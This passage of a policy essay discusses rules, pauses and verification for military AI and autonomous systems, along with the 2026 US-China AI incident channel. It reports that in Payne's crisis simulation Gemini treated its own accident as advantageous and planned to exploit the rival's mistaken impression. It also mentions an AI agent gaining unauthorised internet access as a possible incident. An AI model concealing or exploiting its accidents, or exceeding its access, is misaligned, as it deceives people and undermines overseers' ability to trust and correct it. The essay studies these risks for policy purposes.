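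### Rules that the other side can check

Scharre prefers rules that governments will follow to an impressive document that they ignore. In his interview with Harvard International Review, he suggests the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model for rules on using autonomous systems in contested areas. He also suggests that states be more open about how they review the legality of new weapons, which would let a government describe its safeguards without disclosing its software.

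Rules about behaviour at sea are easier to verify than a delay in software, because a captain can see on her radar when another ship comes too close. Two navies could therefore create a pause by agreeing to keep armed uncrewed boats at least 2 kilometres from each other's ships. At a closing speed of 15 metres a second, a boat that broke the rule would need another 133 seconds to reach the ship. The captain could use that time to call her headquarters or warn the other side, and she would not have to trust the other navy's software settings.

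The same 2 kilometres gives much less time against faster machines. An aircraft at 250 metres a second covers it in eight seconds, and a missile at 300 metres a second in less than seven. Rules on distance would mainly prevent collisions, seizures and misunderstandings between slow craft, and would do little once either side was willing to fire missiles.

In these cases, it could help if a navy announced where it plans to test a swarm, or quickly told the other side that a drone had strayed. But governments may not want to admit to accidents. In Payne's simulation, models sometimes described their own accidents as advantageous. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its rival probably now overestimated Gemini's willingness to take risks, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains. A human leader could also decide not to report an accident because the rival's mistaken impression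 is useful.

A rival may also call a deliberate attack an accident. Even a doubtful explanation can be useful if both governments want to settle the incident, as when China blamed someone junior for seizing the American underwater drone. It is much less useful if one of them is looking for a reason to fight.

China and the United States already hold talks about encounters at sea and in the air. Their militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how they had applied their rules of behaviour over the past year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two militaries could use these meetings to discuss rules for uncrewed boats and aircraft, although the published accounts mention no such rules.

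The maritime talks also show how fragile such arrangements are. The United States and China signed the agreement behind them in 1998. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed 20 months later, in April 2024. The talks thus stopped because of the dispute most likely to bring the two countries' ships into conflict.

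### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The two countries also established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The summit that produced these plans ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

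The channel was not designed as a pause before firing. China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), places the AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, with Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge. Neither man runs a military, so unless the channel also reaches commanders, a call about a runaway drone might have to pass through several offices while the drone keeps flying.

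An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said the United States and China still had to settle what counts as an incident and who would answer the call. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents, since a government cannot warn its rival about an accident a company has hidden from it. They would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other.

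Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 wanted the talks to specify which incidents governments must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if one fails to report.

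The time limit matters most because it affects whether a government deliberates before it retaliates. If an American agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network and Washington calls within ten minutes, Beijing has a reason to investigate first. If the call comes a day later, Beijing may already have responded. Even a prompt call can delay retaliation only if Beijing believes it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

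The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi Jinping said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent was more specific. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes him as saying that both presidents agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions".

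Taken literally, that would rule out much of what both armed forces already do, such as automatic missile defence. Bessent presumably meant something narrower, since he also said that AI should not independently authorise major military operations. The Czech outlet Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, points out that China's account of the meeting mentioned no limits on particular military systems. It also asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each attack. TechRadar adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

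After these meetings, the channel was still a plan, and its most important terms were not settled. The governments had set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Bessent had said earlier in the month that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Sharing methods could be useful, but it would not commit either military to wait.

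### Evidence that would change minds

Armies could test whether pauses lose battles by simulating the same engagement many times, with and without a pause, against an opponent who knows about the pause and adapts to it. If a force normally loses 10 per cent of its engagements, researchers would need about 690 engagements under each rule, by a standard calculation, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 15 per cent. That is too many for live exercises but easy for a simulator, and the army could then check the simulated results in a smaller number of field trials.

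Supporters of a general minimum pause would have to shorten it or add exceptions if losses rose sharply in deliberate strikes. If losses rose only in missile defence and swarm combat, advocates of speed could no longer use those cases to oppose pauses elsewhere. Records from Ukraine could also help if they showed how often a target escaped or a drone was lost in the seconds before a pilot approved the attack.

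A better version of Payne's experiment would use identical scenarios with and without a final turn, separately vary how long players had for each decision, and include experienced officials as well as language models. If less time per decision led to more escalation even without a final deadline, the case for protected time in a crisis would be much stronger. If only the final deadline mattered, governments should put more effort into removing the reasons to strike before a certain hour.

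Two allies could test verification without revealing anything to a rival. One would secretly remove the pause from some of its weapons, and the other's inspectors would try to find those weapons using only the access a treaty might allow. In the example above, the inspectors would need to catch more than a quarter of the removals. Regular success would weaken the objection that a mutual pause is impossible to check, although a hostile state would hide its changes more carefully than an ally.

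When one government has an accident that the other has not yet noticed, a prompt and accurate warning through the incident channel would be good evidence that rivals can share information against their short-term interest. If the channel stops operating in the next crisis over Taiwan, as the maritime talks did in 2022, a mutual pause that depends on such contact will be hard to defend.
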